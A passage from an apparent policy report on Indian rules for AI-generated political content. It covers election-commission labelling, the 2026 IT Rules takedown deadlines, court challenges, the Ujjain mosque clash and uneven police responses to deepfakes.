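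### Ten percent of the screen

The Election Commission first asked parties to label AI material in January 2025. Eleven days later the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed Delhi and was fighting an election there, posted an AI-made video of chandeliers and lavish rooms as a first look at Modi's new residence. The party presented the video as real even though it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which helped fact-checkers at Alt News identify it as AI-made.

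A more detailed advisory followed on October 24, less than two weeks before Bihar began voting. The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* quotes its main terms. A label such as "AI-Generated" had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, and the metadata had to name whoever made the content. Parties could not publish material that misrepresented a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way likely to deceive voters. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that parties also had to keep internal records of all their AI material and, as in 2024, remove misleading content from their official channels within three hours of a notice. The advisory applies to every election until the commission withdraws it.

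The record-keeping duty is useful because it gives the commission something to inspect when a party denies having made a video. But the advisory deals with deception, and the party videos about Muslims were a different problem. An "AI-Generated" label on "Assam without BJP" would have been accurate but would not have changed its message about Muslims. The commission's code of conduct forbids appeals to religious hatred, but it takes effect only when the commission announces an election, and the BJP branches posted the Assam, Bengal and Delhi videos of 2025 months before that.

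### The 2026 amendment to the IT Rules

The national government's rules apply to everyone all year. They depend on Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects a platform from legal responsibility for what its users post as long as it follows the government's rules and removes unlawful material once it knows about it. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a platform "knows" only when it receives a court order or an official notice. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the protection covers any "intermediary" that stores or sends records for others, including telecom companies, search engines and social media.

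The amendment took effect on February 20, 2026. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on the government portal Vikaspedia, defines "synthetically generated information" as pictures, video or sound recordings that are created or altered by computer, appear real, and show a person or event in a way that viewers would probably take for the real thing. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the definition excludes text, routine editing in good faith and tools that improve accessibility or translation.

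Mondaq also notes that the definition is not restricted to AI, so the spliced Amit Shah clip of 2024 would probably qualify. Miscaptioned footage would not, because nobody has altered it, and neither would a typed rumor, such as a claim that a mob has burned 200 houses. Miscaptioned footage and typed rumors account for much of the false material in the cases from Muzaffarnagar to Narail.

For material that does qualify, a large social media platform must take three steps before a post appears:

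1. It asks the user to declare whether the content is synthetic.
2. It uses technical tools to check the answer.
3. It puts a prominent label on anything that the user or the tools identify as synthetic.

SCC Online (2026) describes further duties for lawful AI content. Audio must begin with a spoken disclosure, and where technically feasible, files must carry permanent metadata that identifies the tool used. Platforms must not let users remove the label or the metadata. The ministry's October 2025 draft proposed a label covering 10% of the image, but the ministry later required only a "prominent" one, so only labels on campaign material have a fixed size.

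The amendment also shortened the deadlines for removing content of every kind:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint about certain other unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

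A platform that fails to check users' declarations or misses a deadline risks losing its legal protection, according to Raghuvanshi (2026). It keeps that protection when it removes content under the rules, even by automated means, according to Vikaspedia. A platform therefore risks very little by wrongly deleting a lawful post, but it could become liable for what its users publish if it leaves up an unlawful one.

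### The government's case, the objections and the courts

Officials argue that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). The simulation by Melo and colleagues suggests they are right about the speed. The ministry narrowed its draft definition after complaints, and a rule against realistic forgeries is easier to defend than the vague bans on false news in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

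Critics object mainly to the rest of the package. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) says the draft dealt mostly with synthetic media, while the final rules shortened deadlines for all content without consultation on that change. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, made a similar complaint and said the rules undermined constitutional protections. Nobody can seriously contest an order in three hours, so platforms will tend to comply first and leave many of the decisions to software.

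A case in the Delhi High Court illustrates the danger. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, asked the court to restore access in India to two of its Instagram reels reporting on Supreme Court proceedings, and challenged the rules on automated blocking. On November 19, 2026, the court asked the other side to respond. It has not decided whether the removal was unlawful, but reports on court proceedings are unlikely to contain incitement.

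The courts have otherwise done little to constrain the government. Most of the litigation concerns Sahyog, a home ministry portal through which officials send removal notices to platforms. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the portal. By August 2026 X was asking the Gujarat High Court to modify an order requiring the company to join it, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

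The comedian Kunal Kamra, who had helped defeat an earlier government plan for an official fact-checking unit, filed another challenge in the Bombay High Court, this time to the government's Sahyog portal (Das (2026), in *Kunal Kamra Moves Bombay High Court Challenging 'Sahyog Portal'*). Benwal (2026) reports in *'Ordinary Policemen Directing Content Take Down'* that Kamra argued in April that ordinary policemen were ordering the removal of anything they found objectionable. A 2025 amendment allows only senior officers to send such notices, and those in the police must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general, so if Kamra is right, officers are ignoring that safeguard. The court gave the government until late July to reply.

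In March 2026 the government proposed to go further. A joint statement published by Amnesty International (2026) objected to draft changes to blocking powers that currently apply to publishers of news and streaming content. The rules define news as any "newly received or noteworthy content", which would include a phone video of a riot. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and human rights groups, called the draft a risk to free expression and due process in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), although the ministry had presented the changes as a clarification.

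### Labels and deadlines inside encrypted chats

Many rumors that lead to attacks spread through WhatsApp, where these rules have little effect. WhatsApp could ask users whether a picture is synthetic, but because of encryption it couldn't check their answers without scanning files on their phones, which would end much of their privacy. Someone who knowingly shares a forgery is also unlikely to declare it, and a relative who forwards it may not know it is fake.

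Labeling a file when an AI tool creates it is the more promising approach, since a visible mark stays on the picture as people forward it. But anyone can crop out the mark, and a screenshot does not copy the hidden metadata. People can also run open-weight generators on their own computers, where no company can add a label. Labels would mostly remain on material whose makers did not care about hiding its origin. Unmarked fakes could even become more convincing if people learned to trust anything without a label.

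A removal deadline has a different weakness in private chats. The three hours begin when the platform receives an order, and officials are unlikely to find a message in a private group. On Facebook, one order can remove a post for everyone, but WhatsApp cannot search for the thousands of copies in other people's chats. It can act on accounts that users report, as it does with spam, but this depends on group members being willing to report their neighbors.

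### The mosque in Ujjain

Ujjain, in the state of Madhya Pradesh, will host a huge Hindu festival, the Simhastha, in 2028, and the administration is widening a road for it. Mehta (2026) reports in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive; 10 Booked, 2,500 Police Deployed* that a part of the Shahi Masjid about nine feet long and four feet wide stood in the way. The administration said the mosque's committee had agreed to the removal of that part, but other Muslims had not agreed. The state head of AIMIM, a mainly Muslim party, accused some people of bargaining away the mosque to protect their businesses, and a court hearing was still scheduled.

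The Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026) gives the fullest account of the clash, based mainly on the police:

- **Sunday, September 27.** An Instagram post asked people to come to Chhatri Chowk, a square in the area. Another video called them to the mosque at 2 a.m. People began gathering there that night.
- **Monday, September 28.** From about 8 a.m. news spread that work was starting, and the crowd grew. A local man posted a video saying that police had brought an excavator and that everyone should hurry to the mosque. People pushed past barricades, and some threw stones. Police used tear gas and canes.
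- **Tuesday, September 29.** Police sealed off the surrounding 500 meters and kept reporters out from 10 a.m. while the removal continued.

Police counted six injured officers. Another Hindi newspaper, Amar Ujala (2026), reports that after a fresh agreement local people took down the section themselves.

Police said some accounts also posted fake AI-generated videos and, according to Jagran, that posts falsely claimed the whole mosque was coming down. Neither newspaper describes what the AI images showed. The police claim is hard to assess without that detail, because a crude picture of a ruined mosque would be a very different provocation from a realistic video of officers desecrating it.

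The calls to gather meet the first grade of evidence because two of them circulated the day and night before the clash. They probably meet the second too, because they named the place where people then assembled. The evidence for the AI material is weaker. Police cite it, but they were one side in the clash. They had used tear gas on a crowd opposing a demolition they were there to protect, and a story about influencers, outsiders and AI drew attention away from that decision. The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026) reports that people were at the site overnight to oppose the work, so at least some of the crowd had arrived before the Monday posts.

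Nobody has made a proper comparison, but similar clashes have happened without AI. In February 2024 officials demolished a mosque and religious school in Haldwani, in the northern state of Uttarakhand, and that November a court-ordered survey of a mosque began in Sambhal, in Uttar Pradesh. In both towns the threat to a mosque was enough to set off fighting between crowds and the police, and several people died. Synthetic media had no known role. In Ujjain the threat was also real, although smaller than some posts claimed. The AI images may have added to the anger, but they were probably not needed to start the clash.

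The police had prepared far better than the police in Ramu or Muzaffarnagar. They had about 2,500 officers in place, watched the area by camera and drone, and stopped some people at the district border the night before. This may have kept the clash from becoming a riot between communities. But they had no believable way to tell people that most of the mosque would stay. The committee that had agreed to the plan was better placed to do that, though AIMIM's accusation suggests that people would have been divided over whether to believe the committee too.

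Police then acted against online content. On Monday evening Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) reported that seven people had been named in a case and 15 detained. By Tuesday there were eight cases against more than 30 people, plus a case against four young men over online content. By October 1 police had had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked, according to Nai Dunia. The blocking came three days after the clash, so it could not have prevented it, and it's unclear how many of the accounts had called for violence rather than only posted footage of it. Even a removal order sent at 8 a.m. on Monday and fully obeyed three hours later would have come too late to affect most of that morning.

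### Politicians, police officers and communities

The Ujjain arrests show that Indian police can move quickly against incitement. They do so unevenly, judging by the best-known cases.

| Content | Subject | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| AI video by Congress's Bihar branch, September 2025 | Modi's late mother, scolding him | Delhi police case within days; Patna High Court ordered removal a week after the post |
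| AI video by the BJP's Assam branch, September 2025 | Muslims "taking over" the state | Police cases; the party deleted it; the Supreme Court asked for replies in October |
| AI video passed off as security footage, October 2026 | A policeman misbehaving with a woman | Arrest within three days |
| Altered speech, November 2026 | BJP president Nitin Nabin | Police case two days after the speech |

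The Nabin video falsely showed him making remarks about China, Pakistan and an Indian fighter jet. A BJP delegation complained on a Monday, and Delhi police had registered a case by the next day, according to IANS's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026). The party also wanted the police to have the video removed and to identify the accounts that spread it. The clip could embarrass Nabin, but it did not accuse any community of wrongdoing.

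The policeman video was more serious. According to webindia123, it began circulating on October 3, the day of a protest in Delhi against the voter-roll revision, and police say its maker admitted that he wanted protesters to attack officers. If so, he was trying to start violence with synthetic media, and stopping him was reasonable. But the account comes from the police, and Indian courts generally don't accept confessions made to police officers. Three women who said they were journalists had also complained that officers manhandled and sexually harassed them at the same protest. The fake may make their complaint easier to dismiss, an example of the liar's dividend.

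Some of the difference is reasonable because a forgery is easier to prove than incitement, as was also true in 2024. Four cases are also too few to establish a pattern, and the press is more likely to cover cases with famous victims.

Still, the gap is hard to explain by legal difficulty alone. The charges in Ujjain included promoting enmity between groups and insulting religious beliefs, and both could plausibly apply to a video that compares Muslims to pests. The people accused in Ujjain were mostly young local men with Instagram accounts, whereas the Assam video came from the party that ran the state and its police.

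The new rules widen this gap. A politician who appears in a deepfake can complain of impersonation and expect its removal within two hours. When a video shows a community as an invading mob, nobody has been impersonated, so the community must use a slower complaint procedure or hope that an official sends a notice requiring removal within three hours. That official works under the governing party, even when the party posted the video.
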